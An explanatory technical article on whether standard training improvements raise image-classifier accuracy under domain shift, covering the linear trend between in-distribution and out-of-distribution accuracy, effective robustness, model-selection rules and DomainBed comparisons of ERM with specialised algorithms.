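# Do better optimisers, data augmentation and backbones improve accuracy under domain shift as they do on ordinary test data?

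## The question and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Suppose a team trains one on photographs, paintings and cartoons to recognise seven kinds of object, such as horses and guitars, and then has to use it on sketches. It does well on new photographs but worse on the sketches, which lack the colour and most of the texture of the training pictures. Three standard ways to raise its accuracy are a better optimiser, stronger data augmentation and a larger backbone. Each usually helps on ordinary test data. The team wants to know whether they will help as much on the sketches.

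Using the PACS benchmark, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* that optimisation, augmentation and backbone are key to accuracy under domain shift as well as on ordinary test data. PACS contains 9,991 images in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), and researchers train models on three styles and test them on the fourth. How widely the conclusion holds depends partly on experiments and partly on what counts as an improvement.

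### Definitions

The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the network's weights based on its errors on a batch of training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, while Adam, the most common alternative, sets a separate step size for each weight based on that weight's recent gradients. Data augmentation alters the training inputs, for example by cropping or recolouring them, to make them more varied. The backbone is the main network. Teams usually start with one pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it for their own task.

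All three fit within empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is simply ordinary training. ERM looks for the weights that minimise the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over the n training examples, where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. It pools the photographs, paintings and cartoons and makes no use of which is which.

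In-distribution (ID) accuracy, also called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test accuracy, is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Here that data is the photographs, paintings and cartoons that the team kept out of training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on data from a different distribution, here the sketches. A domain shift is a change of source, style, place or time between training and test data while the task stays the same.

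*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describes two kinds of shift. It treats all data as a mixture Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is that domain's share. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training, as the sketches are. In subpopulation shift, every test domain occurs in training but the shares change, and the usual concern is accuracy on the worst-served group. One WILDS task is to flag toxic online comments, with domains defined by the demographic groups that the comments mention. For a model trained with ERM, average accuracy on this task was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%.

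Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. A sketched horse looks unlike a photographed one, but "horse" is the right label for both. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but disappears or reverses elsewhere. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with coloured shapes. If most ellipses in the training set are blue and most hearts are red, a network can learn to predict shape from colour, and it will then fail on a test set that combines shapes and colours evenly. Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, is harsher because the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

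These kinds of shift overlap. Colour may well be a shortcut in the photographs and paintings too, and if so, the sketches combine covariate shift with a broken spurious correlation. The distinction still matters, because a network that makes fuller use of colour gains ID accuracy, but on the tinted digits this also lowers its OOD accuracy.

### Three claims

People who discuss the subject often run together three claims:

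1. Across many models, ID and OOD accuracy correlate.
2. A given change, such as replacing Adam with SGD, improves both.
3. ID accuracy, or the set of factors behind it, settles OOD accuracy, and nothing else matters.

The correlation does not show that any particular change improves both accuracies. In a set of a thousand models with ID accuracies from 50% to 95%, the correlation would get nearly all its strength from that wide range. Suppose a new optimiser moved one model from 90% ID and 79% OOD accuracy to 91% ID and 78% OOD. Both results would lie in the same crowded part of the plot, so the correlation coefficient would hardly change, even though the classifier had become worse on sketches. The best models on such a plot may also combine larger backbones, longer training and better pretraining data, and the slope does not separate the effects of each.

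The correlation also does not show that ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy. A coefficient of 0.95 leaves about a tenth of the variance in OOD accuracy unexplained, and that tenth accounts for most of the difference in OOD accuracy between models with nearly equal ID accuracy. Nor is a correlation among models trained on one dataset evidence about models trained on another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which supplied much of the evidence for the correlation, states that it is unclear whether raising ID performance is the only way, or even the best way, to raise OOD performance. It also reports that on a dataset of tumour tissue, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at a new hospital.

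Even if ID accuracy completely determined OOD accuracy, improving the first could worsen the second. That would happen if the curve linking the two sloped downwards. Colored MNIST comes close to this case. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) notes that the dataset's flipped colours induce a negative correlation between validation and test accuracy.

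So the three claims need different evidence. A scatter plot of many models is enough to show the correlation. To show that a change improves both accuracies, researchers have to make that change and hold everything else fixed. The claim that nothing else matters is the easiest to refute, since it takes only one solid counterexample.

### The trend line and effective robustness

Near 100%, a further point of accuracy is much harder to win than at 60%, so a plot of raw accuracies tends to bend. Miller and colleagues straighten it with the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It sends 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2. Their procedure is to train many models on one dataset, measure each on an ID and an OOD test set, and plot one point per model. On several benchmarks the points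 fall close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Some researchers use the logit, log(a/(1 − a)), instead of the probit.

For example, a hypothetical line of this kind might have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. An ID accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.842. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.342, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 63.4%. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.282, so the same subtraction gives 0.782, or an OOD accuracy of about 78.3%.

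Suppose longer training moves the team's classifier along the line from the first of these points to the second. Its ID accuracy rises by 10 points and its accuracy on sketches by about 15, so the gap between the two shrinks from 16.6 points to 11.7. But it does no better on sketches than any other model on this line with 90% ID accuracy. The answer to the owner's question can therefore be "yes, and more than on photographs" even if no one has found a way to solve domain shift.

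For the other kind of gain, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β is the OOD accuracy that the trend line predicts. A model with 90% ID and 82% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 82 − 78.3, or about 3.7 points. A change that takes a model there from 90% and 78.3% has lifted it above the line, and the ID test set gives no hint of the improvement.

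Taori and colleagues wanted the measure because ID accuracy confounds direct comparisons. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points while the first lost only 5. On the invented line above, the first model would be 11.6 points above the prediction and the second 2.3 points below it.

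High effective robustness does not by itself make a model good. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can produce it. If the model at 90% ID and 78.3% OOD guesses half the time among seven labels, its accuracy drops to about 52% ID and 46% OOD. The line predicts 33% OOD at that ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is about 13 points, even though guessing has made it much less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. The two measures had opposite signs in their test of small changes between video frames. Models trained to withstand adversarial examples (images with tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, while the average relative robustness for one common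 architecture, ResNet-50, was −8.5 points.

Effective robustness also depends on the baseline models used to define the line and on the ID test set, neither of which can be seen from the number alone. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses baseline models trained from scratch on the reference dataset, so that any distance above the line measures what pretraining adds. When models are trained on different datasets, there is no neutral choice of ID test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection drawn from Flickr, and the results change with the dataset used for the ID test. A model that lies above the line on one shift may not do so on another. *Do Generalisation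 Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the part of a language model's OOD scores explained by its ID performance and finds no clear common trend across OOD test sets in what remains.

The raw gap between ID and OOD accuracy has a different weakness, because the new data may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model trained to detect wheat heads in European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in North America, any model will miss more of it there, wherever it was trained. They therefore keep the test data fixed and vary the training data. A model trained on both regions scored 63.3% on the test fields and one trained only on European fields scored 49.6%, so the shift accounts for the 13.7-point difference. For the sketches, the equivalent comparison would be with the same classifier trained on a set that included some sketches.

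### Equal budget and equal accuracy

There are two fair ways to compare, say, two optimisers under domain shift. One is to give both the same training budget and the same opportunity for tuning, then compare their OOD accuracies. The other is to compare the OOD accuracies of models that have equal ID accuracy but were trained with different optimisers. Naganuma and colleagues did both. They fixed the number of epochs (passes through the training data) for each task and compared the best tuned results. They also sorted their models into ten bins by ID accuracy and compared the optimisers' average OOD accuracy within each bin.

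The two methods can disagree. Suppose that, within the same budget, optimiser A reaches 90% ID and 78.3% OOD accuracy, which is on the invented line, while B reaches only 85% and 74%. At equal budget, A's OOD accuracy is 4.3 points higher. But the line predicts 70.4% OOD accuracy for a model with 85% ID accuracy, so if A's earlier checkpoints lie on the line, B's OOD accuracy is 3.6 points higher at equal ID accuracy. Both results are valid. The owner can use the equal-budget comparison to choose an optimiser, while the equal-accuracy comparison is evidence about whether the optimiser affects OOD accuracy other than through ID accuracy, and so about the claim that ID accuracy alone determines OOD accuracy.

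Matching on ID accuracy has drawbacks. A team may have to stop the stronger optimiser early, or use poor settings for it, to bring it down to the weaker one's accuracy, and the comparison then involves models that nobody would deploy. The match can also be too loose to remove the effect of ID accuracy. A bin that runs from 80% to 90% spans nearly 15 points of predicted OOD accuracy on the invented line, so two optimisers whose models cluster at opposite ends of it would look different simply because their ID accuracies differ.

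For language models, the counterpart of equal ID accuracy is equal pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text like its training text. *Nexus* (2026) describes a change to existing optimisers that leaves the loss nearly unchanged but improves results on later tasks.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Every training run involves hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the team fixes in advance, and it produces many checkpoints. Someone has to choose among the results, and the basis for that choice can change a comparison as much as the optimiser does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out three methods in DomainBed, their test suite for domain generalisation:

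- With a training-domain validation set, the team keeps back part of the photographs, paintings and cartoons and picks the model that does best on them.
- With leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, it trains without the cartoons, tests on the cartoons, repeats this for the other two styles, and picks the settings with the best average.
- With oracle selection, it picks the model that does best on labelled sketches.

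Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider oracle selection invalid for benchmarking because it requires access to the test domain. When they use it, they evaluate each algorithm on the test domain at most 20 times, once for each choice of hyperparameters, and only at the final checkpoint.

Oracle selection can also favour the wrong method. Suppose two optimisers both average 75% on sketches across 20 hyperparameter settings, with roughly normal scatter, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 point and the second has one of 4. The best of 20 draws is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so oracle selection gives about 76.9% for the first optimiser and 82.5% for the second. If ID accuracy is unrelated to sketch accuracy across these settings, a team that selects on its training domains should expect 75% from either.

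A compromise is to validate on domains that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Koh and colleagues do this with wildlife photographs, using different cameras for the training, validation and test sets. Whatever the selection rule, pretraining can still leak information about the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the formal definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, and sketches are not an unseen domain for a backbone pretrained on thousands of them.

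The studies of the three factors differ in how they select settings. Sivaprasad and colleagues used an oracle. Naganuma and colleagues used one for their table of best results but tuned on ID validation accuracy for the comparison in bins. An oracle score shows what some setting of the classifier could achieve on sketches, but the owner cannot find that setting without labelled sketches. An owner who had labelled sketches could also add them to the training set.

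## The linear trend across 3,000 image classifiers

The evidence for the correlation came out of a concern about overfitting. By 2018, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on the same test sets, mainly those of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. If the classifiers had adapted to those particular images, their scores would drop on new images of the same kind, and the drop would be largest for the newest models, which came after the most tuning.

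Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and measured drops of 4 to 10 points, but the newer, more accurate models dropped less. A year later the group took on ImageNet as well. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They ended up with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. In percentage points, the new accuracies were roughly

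CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

The drops probably came from small differences in how people had chosen the images. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how often crowdworkers had picked an image as an example of its class. On the version with an average pick rate of 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set, and on the version with a rate of 93% it was 2.1 points higher. So a shift that few people would notice can lower accuracy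 by more than ten points without changing how the models rank.

Taori and colleagues then tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The linear trend appeared again on several natural shifts, such as household objects photographed in odd poses and frames taken from videos, with fits that ranged from very tight to fairly loose. The line bent on ImageNet-A, whose makers selected photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance there, while among more accurate models each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Later models' rapid progress on that test set reflects how its makers built it more than the effect of domain shift.

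Taori and colleagues also checked whether robustness to artificial shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. Many researchers test robustness by adding noise, blur or simulated fog to existing images, because new photographs are expensive to collect and label. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to such corruptions barely correlated with effective robustness on the remade ImageNet test set (r = 0.24). For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05. A team that has made its classifier resistant to artificial blur therefore has little reason to expect it to do better on new photographs than its ID accuracy predicts.

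### The 2021 testbed

These results covered ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and close relatives, and mostly convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how far beyond these the linear trend held. They applied the procedure described earlier (train on one dataset, test on two, plot the results) to more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many on checkpoints saved during training.

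The models were deliberately varied. Some were older methods that work directly on pixel values, such as nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training image), random forests and ridge regression. Others were convolutional networks from a decade of research, and a few were vision transformers, a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches. About 1,900 of the 3,000 models were trained on CIFAR-10, so the total depends heavily on one small dataset.

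R² in the table below is the share of the variance in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Remade test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second remake, other annotators | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
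| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Images from ImageNet | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | Artificial brightening | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Remade test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, new textures | Background of rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | FMoW, later years | Year and region of satellite images | 0.984 | 162 |
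| iWildCam, pretrained models | iWildCam, new cameras | Camera location | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | iWildCam, new cameras | Camera location | 0.536 | 63 |

FMoW and iWildCam matter most here because they come from real applications. In FMoW, a model identifies the use of land or buildings in satellite images. It is trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Its OOD score can be its average accuracy or its accuracy in the world region where it does worst, usually Africa, and the fit was about as good with either score. In iWildCam, a model identifies the animal in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places. The fit was looser there, partly because of measurement error. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, and the score that Miller and colleagues used gives each species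 equal weight. Pretrained models also followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

For the team with the sketches, the closest evidence comes from ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes. Taori and colleagues found that it broadly follows the same pattern as their other dataset shifts. Miller and colleagues added nearest neighbours and other weak methods to the ImageNet-Sketch plot, and the new points fell fairly close to a line fitted only to ordinary neural networks.

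Even with an R² of 0.99, the error in predicting a single model's accuracy depends on how widely the models are spread. If the OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 0.027, or about half a point of accuracy near 90%. With the same spread, the R² of 0.984 for the satellite images leaves a typical error of about 2.4 points near 60%, which is as large as many of the gains that researchers report for new training methods. The remade CIFAR-10 test sets also have only about 2,000 images each, so sampling error alone gives each accuracy an uncertainty of around a point either way. The line is therefore very good at separating strong models from weak ones but much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

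### Varying the training settings

Those plots mix models that differ in many ways at once. In the experiment closest to the team's question, Miller and colleagues varied the settings within three families of model: ridge regression on pixels, random features (a somewhat stronger classical method), and ResNet convolutional networks.

For the ResNets, they tried depths from 18 to 101 layers and learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. They varied momentum, the share of each step that the optimiser carries into the next, from 0.33 to 0.99. They also varied weight decay, a regulariser that pulls the weights towards zero, over ten orders of magnitude. They tested the networks after each of 350 passes through the data, and trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

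On CIFAR-10.2, all of these changes moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. Longer training raised ID and OOD accuracy together along the line, and cutting the training data lowered them together. A well-tuned small model and a badly tuned large one with equal ID accuracy had nearly equal OOD accuracy.

Miller and colleagues repeated the full set of checks on CINIC-10, on artificial fog and on the satellite images. R² stayed above 0.99 except for accuracy in the worst region, where it fell as low as 0.91. On YCB-Objects, where models estimate an object's position in a rendered scene, they varied only the size of the training set. Taori and colleagues had earlier found much the same on ImageNet when they cut the number of images per class by factors of up to 32 and, separately, reduced the number of classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness on the remade test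 set.

This result supports the claim that a change which improves ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy, at least for these settings and these shifts. But it answers only part of the team's question. The optimiser settings were learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Miller and colleagues did not compare SGD with Adam here, and Naganuma and colleagues later found that the two differed in OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy. The sweeps were also extremely wide. A learning rate of 10 can ruin a network, and so large a spread can hide differences of one or two percentage points among the best settings.

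The experiments produced one exception to the linear trend. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models fine-tuned with weight decay tended to lie above the line for those fine-tuned without it. This had little practical use, because the models that scored best on both the old and the new cameras were fine-tuned without weight decay.

### Why a tight line is surprising

Older theory gave no reason to expect any of this. Domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from one distribution to another, offers guarantees of the form

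|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the two distributions and d measures the distance between them. One choice for d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

This bound is too loose to predict much about accuracy on the remade ImageNet test set. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, dropped by 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the total variation distance d must be at least 0.125, sampling error aside. Even if d is exactly 0.125, the bound allows a model with 80% on the original test set to score anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5% on the new one, whereas the fitted line gives 68.6%. It also allows a model with 85% on the original test set to do worse on the new one than a model with 75% on the original.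 The bound is even looser for photographs and sketches. Almost anyone can tell the two apart, so d is close to 1 and the bound allows nearly any accuracy.

Bounds like this make OOD accuracy predictable only when the two distributions are so close that ID and OOD accuracy must be nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy was highly predictable even when it was well below ID accuracy. This does not contradict the bounds, which must hold for every classifier, including ones nobody would train. But the shifts, or the classifiers people do train, must in some way be far more regular than the bounds require.

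### A Gaussian account of the line

Recht and colleagues had already sketched one possible explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the inverse of the probit. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean m and variance v², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v²))

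On the probit scale this is a straight-line function of s. A second test set with a different m and v² gives another straight-line function of s, so the two probit accuracies are also linear in each other. But this assumes most of what needs explaining, because if a single number for skill describes a classifier completely, nothing else about the classifier can matter under shift. Recht and colleagues themselves warned against taking this theoretical model as the true explanation.

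Miller and colleagues instead started with a model of the data. It has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, a weighted sum of the numbers in x.

The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. That quantity is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Hence

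ID accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖))

and the probit of ID accuracy is simply θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖), the ratio of signal to noise in the classifier's score.

Now let the distribution shift. The class centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise changes from σ to γσ. So α shrinks or stretches the old signal, β sets how far the centre moves in the new direction, and γ rescales the noise. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

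Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Only the second term can move a classifier off it, and that term depends on how far θ happens to point along Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, and the overlap is typically around 1/√d. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the departure from the line is at most

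(β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

which vanishes as d grows.

The simulation used d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. With these values, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 81.5% OOD accuracy, with a typical deviation of 1.3 points. Nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The derivation assumes that θ is independent of Δ. This holds for any classifier trained only on the original distribution, whatever the optimiser, regularisation or amount of data, and is consistent with the sweeps. The assumption can fail for a pretrained model, because the pretraining data may contain information about Δ. It also fails if an adversary picks the shift after seeing the classifier. With the numbers above, an adversary who moved the class centre against θ by 3% of the length of Δ would cut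 the classifier's OOD accuracy from 81.5% to about 66%.

### When the covariance changes

In that model the noise has the same variance in every direction, before and after the shift, but real images vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, the probit of ID accuracy becomes θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ).

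If the shift multiplies the whole of Σ by a constant γ, every classifier's probit shrinks by the same factor, 1/√γ, and the line survives. Suppose instead that the shift adds independent noise of variance s² in every direction, as a grainy camera sensor might. Then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

and the ratio of the ID probit to the OOD probit is

√(1 + s²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ)

This ratio varies with θ unless Σ has the same variance in every direction, so no single line can fit all classifiers.

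A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an input has two measurements. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only the first measurement has an ID probit of 1, or 84.1% accuracy, and so does one that uses only the second, so ID accuracy does not distinguish them. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to both measurements, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 76.0% and the second's to 54.0%, barely better than guessing.

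Here the training method matters beyond its effect on ID accuracy. Ridge regularisation penalises the large weights that a classifier needs to exploit a faint but clean signal like the second measurement. In the simulations, the linear models that held up best under added noise had strong ridge regularisation.

Miller and colleagues tested this idea on real images. When they added ordinary Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test set, the linear fit was poor, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance partly explains the linear trend, but Miller and colleagues say that neither their model nor the earlier one can predict which real shifts will produce a line. The theoretical line also has no intercept, so a classifier with 50% accuracy on the original test data should keep 50% accuracy under the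 shift, whereas the lines they fit to real data do have an intercept.

### How far the authors went

Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for a few named shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, any model trained by ERM on the original training distribution will have an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the line's prediction. This is a narrower claim than the slogan "accuracy on the line" suggests. They restrict it to ERM because they already knew of models that do not follow the trend, such as ImageNet classifiers applied to CIFAR-10 without further training.

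They also did not claim that improving ID accuracy is the only or best way to improve OOD accuracy. They say plainly that researchers should not work only on ID performance. Some shifts show no linear trend (their clearest example is the tumour images from a new hospital), and better pretraining data sometimes raises models' OOD accuracy above the trend line.

Where the line holds, the owner of the sketch classifier could choose among ERM models by their accuracy on held-out photographs, paintings and cartoons, without needing labelled sketches. But checking that the line holds for sketches takes some labelled sketches, or at least a similar shift that somebody has already measured. The line also sets a standard for any method promoted as a fix for domain shift, which should have positive effective robustness.

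### Later tests

More recent benchmarks partly support this pattern. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, also found that ID and OOD accuracy correlate. Larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but within one family of vision transformers, the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for ID accuracy. Taken at face value, this means the larger models did better OOD only because their ID accuracy was higher.

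*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,444 models and 29 shifted test sets to measure how well various methods rank models without OOD labels. One method relies on the finding that the rate at which two models give the same answer, like accuracy, often follows a linear trend between ID and OOD data. The rank correlation between this method's predictions and the models' true accuracies was 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, 0.909 on PACS and 0.859 on the satellite images, but only 0.508 on the wildlife cameras and −0.637 on the tumour images. These results test the accuracy line only indirectly, since the method can fail for other reasons, but the easy and hard cases are largely the ones that Miller and colleagues identified four years earlier.

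In its survey of earlier work, *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the older ImageNet shift tests have become less challenging for models trained on huge collections of web images. Pretraining may have included images from the test domain, so a high score on these tests is weaker evidence that such a model can handle an unfamiliar domain. The 2021 experiments mostly avoided this problem because most of their models learned only from the ID training set.

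Outside image classification, rankings can be less stable under shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested robot control policies that succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of tasks under normal conditions. Every policy's success rate fell by at least 16 points on average under shift, and the best policies under normal conditions were not consistently the best under shift.

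## Standard training against specialised methods on PACS and DomainBed

Miller and colleagues mostly studied classifiers trained in the ordinary way, while many other researchers were inventing training algorithms for domain shift. Unlike ERM, these algorithms can use each training image's style, so they might teach the network to ignore style and cope better with sketches. On PACS, the best published average accuracy over the four held-out styles rose from 69.2% in 2017 to 84.5% in 2019.

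Nobody could tell how much of that rise came from the algorithms, because the papers used different networks, augmentations and ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to find out. They compared ERM with eight specialised algorithms and gave all nine the same backbone (ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, or a small network for handwritten digits), the same augmentation and the same optimiser, Adam. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

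Four of the specialised algorithms (DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD) push the network to produce features with similar statistics in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates a test on an unseen domain during training.

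The table gives accuracy on held-out domains when the team chooses hyperparameters on its training domains.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0 | 52.0 (Group DRO) |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.1 (several) |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.7 (DANN) |
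| PACS | Style | 85.7 | 86.0 (CORAL) |
| Office-Home | Style | 67.5 | 69.0 (Mixup) |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife camera | 47.2 | 49.3 (MMD) |
| DomainNet | Style | 41.2 | 41.8 (CORAL, MLDG) |
| Average | | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |

The last column favours the specialised algorithms because it reports the best of the eight on each dataset, chosen after the results are known. No single algorithm beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. In the 2021 conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expanded the comparison to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models and found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

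MLDG is the clearest example of where the earlier progress came from. It scored 70.0% on PACS in its original 2018 results and 84.8% in DomainBed. A modern backbone, augmentation and careful tuning therefore added nearly 15 points without any change of algorithm. With the same training setup, the best of the eight algorithms beat ERM by 0.3 points.

On PACS, ERM averaged 85.7% accuracy with model selection on the training domains, 83.3% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 87.1% with an oracle. Accuracy varied widely between styles. With selection on the training domains, ERM scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 77.9% on cartoons. Selecting by cross-validation instead lowered accuracy most on sketches, to 73.5%.

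Many of the specialised algorithms add a penalty whose strength is a hyperparameter, and they become ERM when it is set to zero. This helps explain why most of them do not score far below ERM, though not why none scores clearly above it. ERM did not beat every published score on every dataset. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), an algorithm that mutes the features a network relies on most, had a published PACS score of 87.8%, against 85.5% for ERM in the conference version. ERM's lead over the earlier literature was in the average over four datasets, where it scored 81.9% and the best earlier results on each dataset averaged 81.6%.

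Colored MNIST is an exception. When the test domain reversed the link between colour and label, ERM scored 10.0% and IRM 10.1% with settings selected on the training domains. With settings selected on labelled test data (oracle selection), ERM scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. Some IRM settings therefore largely overcome the spurious correlation, but a team without labelled test data would not have picked them.

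### Why matching the domains helped so little

Most of these algorithms rely on the plausible idea that if the network's final layer represents photographs, paintings and cartoons of horses similarly, it should represent sketches of horses similarly too. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) presents ways to identify where this goes wrong.

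They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a simple classifier, and measure four error rates. In the case of the sketches, they would

1. measure the network's error on the photographs, paintings and cartoons;
2. keep the features, fit a new classifier to labelled sketches, and measure its error on sketches;
3. fit one classifier to all four styles together, and measure its error on sketches;
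4. measure the original network's error on sketches.

If the error is already high at step 2, the features have lost the information needed to recognise a sketched horse. If it jumps at step 3, the features contain that information but encode it differently for sketches than for the other styles. If it jumps only at step 4, a classifier that works for all four styles exists, but training did not find it.

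On Colored MNIST, most algorithms made features more alike across the training domains, but this similarity did not extend to the test domain. On the tumour images from different hospitals, features became more alike across all domains, including the unseen hospital, but less useful for recognising tumours there. Galstyan and colleagues conclude that features which match across domains are neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy on a new domain.

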